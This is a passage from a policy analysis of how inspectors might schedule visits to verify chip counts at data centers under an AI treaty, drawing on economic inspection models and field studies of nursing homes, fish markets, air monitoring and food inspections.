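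1 − (1 − 100/10,000)<sup>100</sup>,

or about 63 percent. Reading 200 on each visit raises it to 98 percent. The inspectorate therefore needs to keep the numbers from earlier visits, even if each count looked correct at the time.

A matching number does not by itself prove cheating. The operator may say that it moved the chips from A to B last month. If so, A should now have fewer chips than inspectors counted there, and they have to return to A to check. Under a fixed rotation or a shuffled cycle, that visit may not be due for years, so the inspectorate needs some visits outside the cycle. It can also reject the operator's explanation if the agreement requires notice of every move and the operator gave none.

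An operator could also claim to have scrapped the missing chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists a required waiting period before eliminating old chips as one measure for verifying that chips do not reach undeclared locations. Inspectors could use the wait to read the serial numbers and watch the chips being destroyed.

Inspectors cannot rely on serial numbers if the labels can be moved between machines. In the alleged smuggling scheme involving Super Micro, the defendants set out replica servers in a warehouse for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025 and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted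 AI servers to China* (2026) dates the second inspection to December. To prepare for it, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, while surveillance cameras recorded them.

No court has yet tested these accusations. If they are true, comparing serial numbers from August and December might not have revealed that the machines were the same, because their owners could change the labels in between. Inspectors would do better with something the operator can't easily reproduce, such as a cryptographic check of a running chip or a numbered seal of their own. If the operator moved sealed servers from site A to site B, inspectors would either find the seals at B or find them broken or missing on their next visit to A.

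### How costly and visible a move would be

The cost of moving a large cluster probably would not by itself stop a determined state. At the prices in the draft treaty, 10,000 H100s cost roughly $310 million, or about $5 million a month over five years. An operator that left the chips idle for a month while it moved them would lose about that much, plus the cost of transport, damage and reinstallation. That is little to spend on concealing the loss of another $310 million worth of chips. If each server holds eight chips and a truck carries 50 servers, the whole cluster fits into 25 trucks.

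The receiving building is a bigger obstacle. It needs enough power, cooling and network cable for 10,000 chips, and it has to stand empty while the chips are elsewhere. That is easier to arrange for a few hundred chips than for a large cluster.

An empty building also draws much less power. Globaia's figures for September 2026 work out at about one kilowatt of capacity per H100-equivalent, so a site with 10,000 would draw up to ten megawatts. If the operator moved the chips, nearly all of that demand would disappear, then reappear at the second site a few weeks later. Scher and colleagues note that power draw, heat and network traffic give outsiders some clues about what a data center is doing. The power comparison that Scher and Thiergart propose for finding undeclared chips could also reveal missing ones. An operator could run electric heaters to keep up the demand, but it would be harder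 to fake the network traffic of a working cluster at the same time.

These signs don't help with uninstalled chips. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that about $510 million worth of servers, enough to buy about 16,000 H100s at the draft treaty's prices, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. A logistics company had repacked servers in unmarked boxes. The servers had not been running in a data center, so removing them caused no drop in power use and interrupted no one's work. Inspectors should therefore be more suspicious of boxed chips in a storeroom than of chips that have been running continuously since the last visit. They could ask the operator to switch on a random sample of the boxed chips.

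Iraq tried to move heavy equipment out of inspectors' reach in 1991. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons program and admit IAEA inspectors. Iraq had secretly built machines that enrich uranium with large magnets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it buried most of this equipment before the first inspection in May, dug it up again and moved it between sites by convoy, all before the inspectors arrived. The second inspection team found it at military camps but could not get in. While guards held the inspectors at the front gate of one camp, a convoy tried to leave by the back. The inspectors photographed it, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

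Dillon and Baute report in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that other governments' analysis of overhead images led the inspectors to an army barracks Iraq had not declared, where it was hiding equipment from its enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Iraq refused to let the team in, so the head of the IAEA went to Baghdad. In July, Iraq declared its enrichment work but still denied trying to build a weapon.

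The Iraq case shows that a state may move bulky equipment repeatedly to keep it from inspectors, and that outsiders can notice. It is not evidence about how states exploit an inspection cycle, because the inspectors were not following one. Data center inspectors would have a harder job because a truckload of servers looks like any other freight. They would probably also have weaker access rights. Dillon and Baute describe the access the Security Council later granted the IAEA in Iraq as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede".

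## Does theory favor predictable or random visits?

Economists who model the timing of inspections find that whether predictable or random visits work better depends on the circumstances. A fixed rotation can let an operator know when it is safe to cheat, which is a reason to make visits random. But if a visit can uncover violations that have already ended, no part of the cycle is safe, and regular visits may work as well as random ones. Regular visits are also better for keeping information up to date, and they make it easy to notice when an inspector fails to turn up.

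### Deterrence and information

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a regulator and a firm whose quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at random, and the firm's quality is more likely to be high after a shock if the firm has been making more effort in private. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality, and the regulator publishes the result. The firm pays no fines, but it earns more when the public thinks well of it. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule and wants the firm to make full effort at all times. For a data center, high quality could stand for an accurate register entry.

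The firm makes full effort only if the next visit is likely to come soon enough. At every moment, the schedule has to satisfy

E[e<sup>−(r + λ)T</sup>] ≥ q.

Here T is the time until the next visit, E is the average over that visit's possible dates, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, and λ is the rate at which shocks arrive. The threshold q is higher when effort costs more. A distant visit motivates the firm less because the firm cares less about distant income and because the firm's quality may change again before inspectors arrive.

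With fixed dates, the firm's motivation is weakest just after a visit, when the next one is furthest away. The regulator has to make the gap between visits short enough to motivate the firm even then, so the motivation is stronger than necessary for the rest of the cycle. With a constant visit rate, a visit is equally likely at any time, however long ago the last one was, so the motivation never changes and the regulator can set it exactly at the threshold. Among yearly schedules, independent draws come closest to a constant rate.

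The longest fixed gap between visits that keeps operators compliant is ln(1/q)/(r + λ), and the lowest constant rate of random visits that does so is (r + λ)q/(1 − q). Suppose that in the illustration r is 0.05 a year, λ is 0.15 a year and q is 0.5. Random visits are then enough at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, which the inspectorate can manage with its budget of 80 visits a year. Fixed visits would have to come every 3.5 years, which takes about 115 visits a year.

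The answer changes if the regulator mainly wants information. Just after a visit it knows the firm's quality, so another visit would add nothing. Its uncertainty then grows quickly at first and more slowly later. In a version of the model where quality varies continuously, the variance of the regulator's estimate t years after a visit is proportional to 1 − e<sup>−2λt</sup>. With λ at 0.15, the variance reaches 26 percent of its maximum after one year, 78 percent after five and 95 percent after ten. A chip count goes out of date in much the same way when operators replace a random share of their chips each year.

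When visits serve only to gather information, there is one best date for the next visit, which balances the cost of the visit against the harm from outdated information. Random dates would bring inspectors back to some sites too early and to others too late. Varas and colleagues find that periodic reviews are best for gathering information, while random visits at a constant rate are best for motivating compliance. Their examples are aircraft checks for periodic reviews and restaurant hygiene inspections for random ones.

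### Two lists for a regulator with both aims

If both aims matter, the best schedule may combine predictable and random visits. Varas and colleagues suggest running it with two lists, an idea that appears in an earlier version of the article (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz 2018). After every visit, a firm goes on the first list, and inspectors leave it alone for a set time. When that time is up, the regulator immediately inspects some firms and moves the rest to the second list, where it visits them at random, regardless of how long they have been there.

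The length of the quiet period may depend on the result of the last inspection. The longer the quiet period, the more firms the regulator must inspect as soon as it ends, because otherwise firms would stop making an effort just after a visit. The table shows the fewest visits that keep operators compliant, using the same invented values as before.

| Quiet period (years) | Share of sites visited as soon as it ends | Average gap (years) | Visits a year for 400 sites |
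|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5.0 | 80 |
| 1 | 22% | 4.9 | 82 |
| 2 | 49% | 4.5 | 88 |
| 3 | 82% | 3.9 | 103 |
| 3.5 | 100% | 3.5 | 115 |

A quiet period of one year requires only two extra visits a year, which seems a small burden in return for not sending inspectors back to a site they have just left. So few are needed because quality changes slowly in this example. A firm that neglects its quality during the quiet period will probably still have low quality when inspectors return. As shocks become more frequent, today's neglect has less effect on what inspectors see later, and the best schedule approaches a constant inspection rate with no quiet period.

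This is a serious limitation for chip inspections. The firm in the model cannot restore its quality whenever it likes, since effort only improves the odds, but a data center operator that has lent out chips can often get them back in a few weeks. If the operator knows that the quiet period lasts a year, it can lend them for eleven months without risking a visit while they are gone.

Varas and colleagues show that fixed dates are best when visits are cheap, and that random visits become part of the best schedule when visits or compliance are expensive enough. A tight limit on the number of visits should have a similar effect to expensive visits, because every visit to one site delays a visit to another. In the illustration, which has five sites for every visit, the best schedule would probably be closer to random than to fixed.

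### When a visit can reveal past violations

Varas and colleagues assume that inspectors see only a firm's present quality. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023), inspectors can also discover what happened earlier. An employer hires a worker who secretly works or shirks on a project. Work produces a breakthrough at rate λ<sub>G</sub>, shirking causes a breakdown at rate λ<sub>B</sub>, and either event ends the project. The employer also ends it if an inspection reveals that the worker has shirked. The employer wants the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the worker working until a breakthrough.

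If inspections are perfect, each visit reveals any shirking since the last one. Fixed and random visits are then equally good, provided the worker's behavior has no effect on how long the project lasts. A worker who shirks the day after a visit will fail the next one, so it isn't safe to shirk just after a visit even if everyone knows the schedule. Ball and Knoepfle conclude that random visits had a clear advantage in earlier models because of what those models assumed inspectors can see.

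The balance changes when the worker's behavior affects how long the project lasts, because an inspection can lead to punishment only if the project is still running. The chance that the project survives to time t, discounted at the rate r, is e<sup>−(λ<sub>B</sub> + r)t</sup> if the worker shirks and e<sup>−(λ<sub>G</sub> + r)t</sup> if the worker works. The first expression determines how much a planned visit deters shirking. The second determines how much the visit costs the employer, who expects the worker to work.

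When λ<sub>G</sub> is larger, fixed visits are best. Ball and Knoepfle give the example of a startup founder who might divert the investor's money. Diverting it delays the breakthrough, so the project will probably still be running when a distant inspection comes due, and the threat of that inspection remains strong. The inspection also has a low expected cost for the investor, since an honest founder may succeed first and make it unnecessary. Spreading the visit over several possible dates at the same expected cost would deter the founder less.

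When λ<sub>B</sub> is larger, random visits are best. A bank that neglects its risks may collapse before a distant inspection, so only a visit that could come soon deters it much. But if the inspector visited either very early or very late, a bank that got through the early period would know that no visit was coming soon. A constant visit rate prevents this, because a visit could come at any time.

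A chip agreement has no obvious equivalent of a breakthrough. The closest thing to a breakdown is a violation that comes to light without inspectors, for example through a whistleblower or a satellite image, and makes the agreement collapse. On that reading, compliance with a chip agreement is maintenance, and the model favors random visits. Their advantage is small if violations rarely come to light this way.

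As an invented example, suppose violations come to light at a rate of 0.3 a year, a 26 percent chance in the first year. The discount rate is 5 percent, and without inspections, cheating forever would be worth 1.5 times as much to the operator as complying. If inspections are perfect, fixed visits would have to come every 3.1 years to deter cheating, while random visits could be 5.7 years apart on average. Across the sites in the illustration, that is about 127 visits a year on a fixed schedule and 70 on a random one.

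### Why a quiet period can be best

Real inspections miss things, and Ball and Knoepfle allow for this by assuming that a violation leaves evidence only with some probability. The longer it goes on, the more likely it is to leave some. The probability of passing an inspection is

exp(−δ × time spent in violation),

where δ is the rate at which violations leave evidence. If δ is 0.7 a year, an operator who has been in violation for one year passes with a probability of 50 percent. After two years the probability is 25 percent, and after five years it is 3 percent.

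Once evidence exists, every later inspection will find it. An operator who passes therefore hasn't left any yet, and another visit soon afterwards will probably find nothing either. If the operator continues the violation after passing, a visit one month later has only about a 6 percent chance of finding evidence. It is better to space visits apart so that new evidence has time to appear.

If λ<sub>B</sub> is below a certain cutoff, this consideration outweighs the benefit of surprise and fixed visits are best. Above the cutoff, the best schedule has three stages. Inspectors first leave the site alone for a quiet period of length s. When it ends, there is a positive chance of an immediate visit. If none takes place, a visit can come at any time from then on, at a constant rate. The length of the quiet period follows from

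e<sup>−δs</sup> = (λ<sub>B</sub> − λ<sub>G</sub>) / (λ<sub>B</sub> − λ<sub>G</sub> + δ).

With δ at 0.7 and the other values from the invented example, the quiet period lasts 1.7 years. When it ends, the site has a 45 percent chance of an immediate visit, then about a 30 percent chance in each further year. The average gap is 3.3 years, while fixed visits would have to come every 2.9 years. Random timing still saves visits, but far fewer than it did with perfect inspections.

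Better detection shortens the quiet period because evidence builds up faster. The period is longer if violations seldom come to light without inspectors, lasting three years when λ<sub>B</sub> is 0.1 a year instead of 0.3.

This schedule looks almost the same as the two lists, but the reasons for the quiet period differ. In the model by Varas and colleagues, the regulator waits because it already knows most of what it would learn from a new visit. The employer in Ball and Knoepfle's model doesn't value information for its own sake, and waits because a visit too soon would have little chance of catching new shirking. Their quiet period depends on lasting evidence, because inspectors will find nothing at the next visit if an operator can remove all traces before the period ends.

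### When the inspector might not turn up

These results assume that the inspector keeps to its schedule. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that fixed visits are best. In its model, a company knows whether it is complying and reports its status to an inspector. Effort makes compliance more likely but cannot guarantee it. The inspector wants the company to make full effort and report truthfully, while spending as little as possible on visits.

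In the best arrangement, a company that reports compliance pays no fine, and inspectors visit it at regular intervals. If a visit shows the report was false, the company pays the maximum penalty. A company that admits a violation pays a fine but gets no visits until it complies again. The initial fine is smaller if the company reports promptly, because without the reduction it might say nothing and hope to fix the violation before the next inspection.

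If companies report truthfully, the inspector learns nothing from a visit, so it is tempted to skip the visit and save the money. When the date is fixed, the company notices immediately if nobody comes. It concludes that the inspector has stopped checking and stops making an effort, which leaves the inspector worse off than if it had paid for the visit. When visits are random, a company that has not seen an inspector for a while cannot tell whether the inspector is skipping visits or the company has not been drawn.

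Random visits also save the inspector nothing if it can't commit to a plan in advance. It will choose between two dates at random only if it expects the same cost from both. It could then always choose one of them at no extra cost, and Achim and Knoepfle show that this is possible without weakening the company's incentives.

If the inspector can commit to random visits, it spends less than it would on fixed visits, sometimes much less. Suppose a company has a discount rate of 5 percent, and about once a year something happens that could disrupt its compliance. With full effort, it complies after 90 percent of these events, and the maximum penalty is worth about 29 years of compliance costs. By Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, an inspector on a fixed schedule has to visit this company every 1.3 years, while one that can commit to random visits needs to come only every five years on average.

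One way for an inspectorate to make such a commitment is to have one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, as Achim and Knoepfle suggest. German banking supervision works this way. The European Central Bank or the German regulator BaFin schedules audits, and the Bundesbank performs them. The body that decides on a visit doesn't bear its cost, so it has no reason to skip it.

An inspectorate with many sites can also visit a fixed share of them each year and publish the results. In the illustration, every member state can check that 80 visits took place, even though no operator can tell whether its own site should have been visited by now. The case for fixed dates is therefore much weaker for an inspectorate with a public record and its own budget than for one that could quietly save money by skipping visits. Even so, a deadline for each site makes missed visits easy to count,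 as with the FDA's overdue inspections of food plants.

### Which chip violations leave traces?

For chips, the choice of schedule depends mostly on whether a later visit can still find evidence of the violation. The table compares five violations.

| Violation | What a later visit can find | What this means for timing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator sells declared chips for good | Missing serial numbers | Fixed and random visits both find the loss, though a long gap delays discovery |
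| Operator replaces missing chips with others of the same model | Serial numbers that are not on the register | As above, if inspectors check serial numbers and labels are genuine |
| Operator lends out chips and gets them back | Nothing, unless seals or cameras recorded the removal | Random visits, including soon after the last one |
| Undeclared chips arrive after one visit and leave before the next | Nothing, unless there is a record at the entrance | Random visits, including soon after the last one |
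| Operator carries out a forbidden training run on declared chips | Nothing in a chip count | Occasional visits are of little use under any schedule |

Ball and Knoepfle also consider evidence that disappears once the worker stops shirking. If it disappears slowly and inspections are accurate enough, their main results generally still hold. If it disappears quickly, random visits are best, because a worker who knows the inspection date can shirk for most of the time between visits and stop just beforehand.

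Seals and cameras can make a violation leave evidence when it otherwise would not. In the illustration, an operator that lends out chips for a year just after a visit in year one has no risk of being caught under a fixed rotation and a 20 percent risk under independent draws. Suppose the loan has a 50 percent chance of leaving lasting evidence, such as a broken seal. Under a fixed rotation, inspectors then have a 50 percent chance of discovering the loan when they return in year six. Under independent draws, they have a 60 percent chance, because they have a 20 percent chance of arriving while the chips are away and, if they don't, a 50 percent chance of finding the evidence later. Adding seals therefore raises the chance of detection by at least 40 percentage points under either schedule, while switching from a fixed rotation to independent draws raises it by at most 20.

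Replacing chips can weaken evidence that would otherwise last, because many serial numbers from the last count will be missing for legitimate reasons. Unless the operator has to document where each chip went, even a permanent sale may be hard to prove after five years.

Regular visits are still useful at sites where violations leave no trace, because the inspectorate also wants to know what is in every building. Varas and colleagues' argument for periodic reviews applies to that goal. The inspectorate could guarantee each site a visit within a set period and add random visits in between.

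### Where a treaty differs from the models

In Ball and Knoepfle's model, an employer fires a worker who fails a single inspection, and the worker loses everything the job was worth. An inspectorate can't dismiss a state, and if the other members ended the agreement, they would also free the violator from its limits, which may be what it wanted. They might also hesitate to end it over one missing batch of chips. If states expect a failed inspection to lead only to negotiations, the visits calculated for the invented examples would be too few to deter violations.

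In Achim and Knoepfle's model, the company can leave at any time, which limits how much the inspector can punish it. If the maximum penalty is too small, the company will not comply even if everyone can always see what it is doing. In the invented example, that happens when the penalty is worth less than about 23 years of compliance costs. States can usually withdraw from treaties, so the harm they would suffer by leaving similarly limits how much they can be punished, and if that harm is small, better timing of visits cannot make up for it.

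The strength of penalties also affects the choice between fixed and random visits. Varas and colleagues expect that adding fines to their model would shift the best schedule toward fixed dates, because firms that fear fines need less motivation from the timing of visits. Treaty penalties may be weak or slow. That would make random timing more valuable, as long as the penalties are still strong enough to deter anyone.

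The models also deal with one firm or worker at a time, while a state may control hundreds of sites. Varas and colleagues apply their two lists to many firms, but each firm acts independently. A state could move its violations to sites in their quiet period, just as it could move them to recently visited sites in a shuffled cycle.

Finally, the models calculate the fewest visits that would secure full compliance, but an inspectorate's fixed budget may be too small for that many. Varas and colleagues mention a 2006 study by the economist Edward Lazear, who found that inspections should be predictable when they are very expensive and random otherwise. Suppose that operators in the illustration comply only if the yearly chance of a visit is at least 40 percent. If the inspectorate spreads 80 visits evenly over all 400 sites, each site has a 20 percent chance and no one is deterred. If it announces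 that it will draw all 80 from a particular 200 sites, each of those has a 40 percent chance and will comply. This works for independent operators, but a single state could move its violations to the other 200.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a classic game in which the number of visits is fixed in advance. The inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the other side can count the visits and violate at most once. While some visits remain, but fewer than the remaining periods, the inspector chooses at random whether to visit and the other side chooses at random whether to violate. If the inspector can commit to its random strategy, the other side instead complies as long as any visits are left. After the last visit, nothing deters it from violating, just as nothing deters a state that has already received its yearly limit of inspections.

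All these models assume that operators work out the risk of a visit and adjust their behavior to it. Testing whether real organizations do so requires field studies, such as *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025), which covers nursing homes.

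## How have inspected organizations behaved between visits?

Many inspected organizations make more effort, or break fewer rules, when they expect a visit. This is hard to measure, because regulators usually learn whether a firm complies only by inspecting it. A few researchers have used payroll records, undercover shoppers and satellite images to see what happens between visits.

### Nursing homes over the inspection cycle

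US law requires an unannounced inspection of every nursing home at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. A team of up to five inspectors spends about five days in the home and can cite it for more than 200 kinds of violation. A home that leaves violations uncorrected for six months risks losing its contracts with Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs.

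Gandhi and colleagues found that 74 percent of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of an inspection in any given week stays close to zero until about week 35 and then rises steeply. A home can therefore tell when an inspection is very unlikely, even though it doesn't know the date of the next one.

The researchers used payroll records from 2017 to 2019, which list every direct-care worker's daily hours, to see what homes did with this knowledge. They combined several staffing measures with the use of antipsychotic drugs and physical restraints into an index of effort that gives staffing hours the most weight. They counted deaths using Medicare records for 2013 to 2019, which include patients who died after leaving the home.

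They then compared each home with itself at different points in the cycle, using week 30 as the baseline. This removes the effects of lasting differences between homes and of anything that affected all homes in the same calendar week, such as a holiday. When comparing survival, they also adjusted for each patient's age, diagnoses and other characteristics at admission.

A nursing home's effort jumps during the inspection, declines for about 20 weeks, stays low in the middle of the cycle, and climbs again as the next inspection becomes likely. Outside the inspection week, these changes are roughly a tenth of a standard deviation of the home's usual week-to-week variation. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks follow the same pattern. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation of extra effort reduces deaths by 5.4 percent, so a tenth of that would reduce them by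 about half a percent.

In the simplest timing models, organizations are least motivated to comply right after a visit. Nursing homes didn't relax that soon because inspectors who found violations could return up to three times to check the corrections, nearly always within 20 weeks. Staffing dropped right after the last revisit. A real chance of an early return seems to keep homes from relaxing after an inspection, so it may also help deter violations at data centers that inspectors have just left.

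### Is the schedule really the cause?

Gandhi and colleagues obtained inspection start dates through a freedom of information request and found that staffing at homes rose only once the inspectors were in the building. If homes were getting tip-offs instead of following the calendar, staffing should have risen in the days before inspectors arrived. Homes also had slightly more violations when an inspection came early, about 0.1 extra for every ten weeks.

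Homes do not seem to admit healthier patients when an inspection is near, which was another possible explanation. Patients' expected survival, based only on what was known at admission, did not change detectably over the inspection cycle.

The best evidence that the inspection schedule affects homes' effort comes from comparing states. In states where inspections are closer together, homes increase their effort more quickly after the midpoint of the cycle. For-profit homes also respond more strongly than non-profit ones. The inspection dates were not random, so there could be another cause, but it would have to follow the inspection cycle and differ between states in the same way.

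Other inspectorates give firms similar opportunities to exploit the schedule. Gandhi and colleagues plotted the chance of an inspection against the time since the last one in nine American settings: nursing homes, New York restaurants, mines, two kinds of subsidized housing, and makers of biologics, tobacco, drugs, and food and cosmetics. In all nine, the time since the last inspection was a good predictor of whether another was imminent. They measured behavior between visits only in nursing homes, so their study doesn't show whether firms in the other eight settings take advantage of this.

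### How much would unpredictable timing help?

The case for random visits depends on how effort responds to inspection risk. In nursing homes, the first few percentage points of weekly risk produce more extra effort than the next few, so spreading the same risk evenly across weeks produces more effort overall. Suppose, for illustration, that effort equals the square root of the weekly risk in percentage points. A home that faces no risk in half the weeks and a 4 percent risk in the other half averages (0 + 2)/2 = 1 unit of effort. With a steady 2 percent risk, it averages √2, or about 1.4 units, for the same number of inspections.

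The opposite can happen if operators ignore low risks. In the earlier example, operators complied only if their yearly chance of a visit was at least 40 percent, so spreading visits evenly deterred nobody.

Gandhi and colleagues built a model to estimate the gain for nursing homes. Each week, a home chooses its effort e. How well it would do in an inspection depends on s, its accumulated effort, which is mostly recent:

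s<sub>t</sub> = 0.75e<sub>t</sub> + 0.25s<sub>t−1</sub>.

Leaving out a negligible linear term, the home's cost in week t is

2.1e<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> + 22.6(e<sub>t</sub> − s<sub>t−1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

Under the first part, each further increase in effort costs more than the last. The second makes sudden changes expensive, because a home that needs many more nurses at once has to pay for overtime, contractors and recruitment. The home weighs these costs against the benefit of fewer violations if inspectors come. The researchers chose the cost figures that best reproduced the observed pattern of effort, then changed the inspection schedule and calculated how homes would respond.

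In the table of results, lives saved are relative to having no inspections. Information is the share of the variation in quality that the regulator can account for in an average week.

| Inspection schedule | Lives saved a year | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly regular, current frequency | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing and frequency | 886 | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable, current frequency | 978 | 54.8% |
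| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |
| Unpredictable, 25% more inspections | 1,225 | 56.8% |

Unpredictable inspections save 10 percent more lives than the current schedule, about the same gain as increasing the number of inspections by 10 percent. Perfectly regular inspections save 12.9 percent fewer lives than the current schedule. Extra inspections also save more lives when homes can't predict them. A 25 percent increase saves another 247 lives a year under unpredictable timing, 226 under current timing and 202 under a regular schedule.

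Unpredictable timing reduces the regulator's information by 2.7 percent, but that figure understates the loss of information that goes out of date. Nearly 47 of the 56 percentage points come from lasting differences between homes, which a regulator would eventually learn under any schedule. Less than 10 points depend on how recent the last visit was, and unpredictable timing removes 1.5 of them, or about a sixth. A regulator counting chips would lose a similar fraction of its information. In the illustration, where a random quarter of the chips is replaced each year, the average share of installed chips that inspectors have seen falls from 53 percent under a fixed rotation to about 43 percent under independent draws, a loss of almost a fifth.

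Random timing would also break the legal deadline of 15 months between visits. If every home had the same 1 in 53 chance of a visit each week, about 29 percent of the gaps would be longer than that. The gain of 92 lives a year comes from a simulation, since no state has inspected its nursing homes this way. The model assumes that homes would understand the new schedule and adjust to it as rationally as they appear to adjust to the present one.

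### What fish vendors learned from inspectors

An experiment in Chile varied the inspection schedule. The government bans the sale of Pacific hake, a threatened fish, every September while it reproduces. For *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. The service's inspectors fined vendors about $200 for selling hake and confiscated the fish.

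The experiment covered 106 groups of vendors, each of which moves between several street markets during the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 groups to inspections and left 23 without them. Of the inspected groups, 39 had visits on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekday and hour, and 44 had unpredictable visits. The researchers separately assigned 34 of the inspected groups to about two visits a week and the other 49 to one. Some areas also got a campaign asking consumers not to buy hake.

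Vendors would hide illegal sales from officials, so trained shoppers posed as customers and tried to buy hake. In 906 visits to stalls, they found that some vendors kept hake out of sight in coolers, while others put fresh hake on ice and claimed they had caught it legally in August. Inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor who said the fish was frozen.

Change in the share of stalls selling hake, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the campaign:

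| Inspection schedule | Hake on open display | Any hake, including hidden or "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −9 points (not significant) | −6 points (not significant) |
| Unpredictable | −24 points | −19 points |
| Frequent | −6 points (not significant) | −7 points (not significant) |
| Once a week | −20 points | −16 points (weakly significant) |

Unpredictable visits clearly reduced illegal sales, while predictable ones may have had no effect. The difference between the two schedules is less certain. It is 13 percentage points for total sales, but each estimate has a standard error of eight or nine points. Unpredictable schedules cost the fisheries service about 10 percent more, because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

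Vendors were about 3.5 times as likely to hide hake where visits were both frequent and predictable as under the other inspection schedules. This comparison is based on 19 groups of vendors, and hiding was rare everywhere. Only about 3 percent of vendors in inspected markets did it.

Vendors still selling hake increasingly used the excuse that it was frozen, from 16 percent in the week beginning 3 September to 71 percent in the last week of the month. Genuine freezing should have become less common, because fish from August would have had to stay frozen for longer. Stalls without freezers were at least as likely as others to sell "frozen" hake. Data center inspectors could create a similar loophole if they regularly accepted one explanation for missing chips, such as repairs.

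In *Slippery Fish*, a later version of the research, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) explain this with a model of learning. A vendor estimates the chance of a visit from how often inspectors have come before. More visits raise the risk of a fine, but each one also teaches the vendor more about what inspectors overlook, which makes hiding more likely to succeed. Once hiding becomes worthwhile for a vendor, it stays worthwhile. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that an inspectorate may do better by holding back some visits, even if they cost almost nothing.

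### Known days and short warnings

Under the US Clean Air Act, many air quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to measure air quality on the other days and found it significantly worse. Polluters cut their emissions briefly on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the cuts. The counties with the largest differences tend to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

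If operators can react within a day, even a few hours' warning may affect an inspection. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, tested this with food inspections in Los Angeles County. Hotels, food courts and grocery stores often contain several kitchens, and inspectors sometimes visit more than one on the same day. Once inspectors start on the first kitchen, staff in the others can guess that theirs are next.

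For each of 1,913 kitchens, Makofske compared inspections on days when inspectors visited only that kitchen with inspections on days when they also visited its neighbors, which can warn a kitchen that inspectors are coming. When a kitchen was the only one visited, inspectors found 7.75 percent more violations and 16.3 percent more of the most serious kind. The effect of a warning could be larger than these differences, because the first kitchen visited on a day with several visits has no warning either, and the data do not record the order of visits, so those inspections cannot be separated out.

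It could also be smaller, because an inspector with several kitchens to finish may spend less time in each one, and Makofske's estimates do not adjust for the inspector's workload. Still, the result suggests that inspectors should enter all the halls of a shared data center at once. If they inspect one tenant at a time, the last tenant might have hours to prepare.

Organizations that run their own monitors can also switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked whether US air monitors stopped working on days when local governments' own forecasts predicted bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. A chip inspectorate that relies on cameras and power meters between visits could similarly check whether outages tend to coincide with deliveries or chip refreshes.

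### Do more frequent visits improve compliance?

The evidence is mixed on whether more frequent inspections work better. In the nursing home simulation, 25 percent more inspections save about 25 percent more lives. Makofske cites earlier studies of American steelmakers, Canadian petroleum storage sites and Norwegian plants that all found better compliance where the estimated chance of an inspection was higher. But in the Chilean fish markets, visiting twice a week seems to have worked less well than visiting once a week.

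The results may differ because fish vendors had more to learn about inspections than nursing homes did. The vendors faced a new enforcement campaign that lasted less than a month and left an obvious loophole. Nursing homes have had regular inspections for decades, and a team that stays for five days is harder to fool than an inspector who walks past a stall. More visits probably help when inspectors are thorough and firms already know the procedure, but help less when firms learn a new way around the rules from each visit.

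Firms can also adapt in ways that reduce the number of recorded violations without changing the outcome. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite research from Ecuador, where the tax authority got better information about firms' revenues. The firms then reported higher revenues but also higher costs, so they paid about the same tax as before. They also cite a scheme for monitoring nurses that worked at first, but officials undermined it, and after 18 months it had no effect. An inspectorate that judged a new schedule by its first year could easily be too optimistic.

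### A simulated audit with a known schedule

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, use a computer simulation to test audit schedules against parties that try to cheat them. The simulation models the regulation of online platforms and AI systems in the European Union. Its data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson make no claim about how real firms behave.

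In one test, a simulated company reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks four of them. If the company knows which four, it reports honestly in those rounds and inflates the figure by five percentage points in the other eight, so the auditor never catches it. Choosing the four rounds at random makes no difference if the company can see which ones were drawn.

If the auditor instead keeps the draw secret, a company that inflates every report is caught in all 30 runs of the simulation, after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guesses the schedule and reports honestly in the rounds it expects to be audited is also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds on average. The simulated companies follow fixed instructions, so a cleverer strategy might do better.

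Secrecy is not enough if the audit is weak. The simulated auditor accepts any error up to

1.96√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the reported share and n is the number of cases behind it. With p at 0.5, the tolerance is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for 100. A company that bases its report on only 100 cases can therefore inflate it by five points even if the auditor checks every round. Burnat and Davidson block this by requiring a minimum number of cases. Chip inspectors could similarly insist on choosing how many serial numbers they read, instead of accepting a small selection from the operator.

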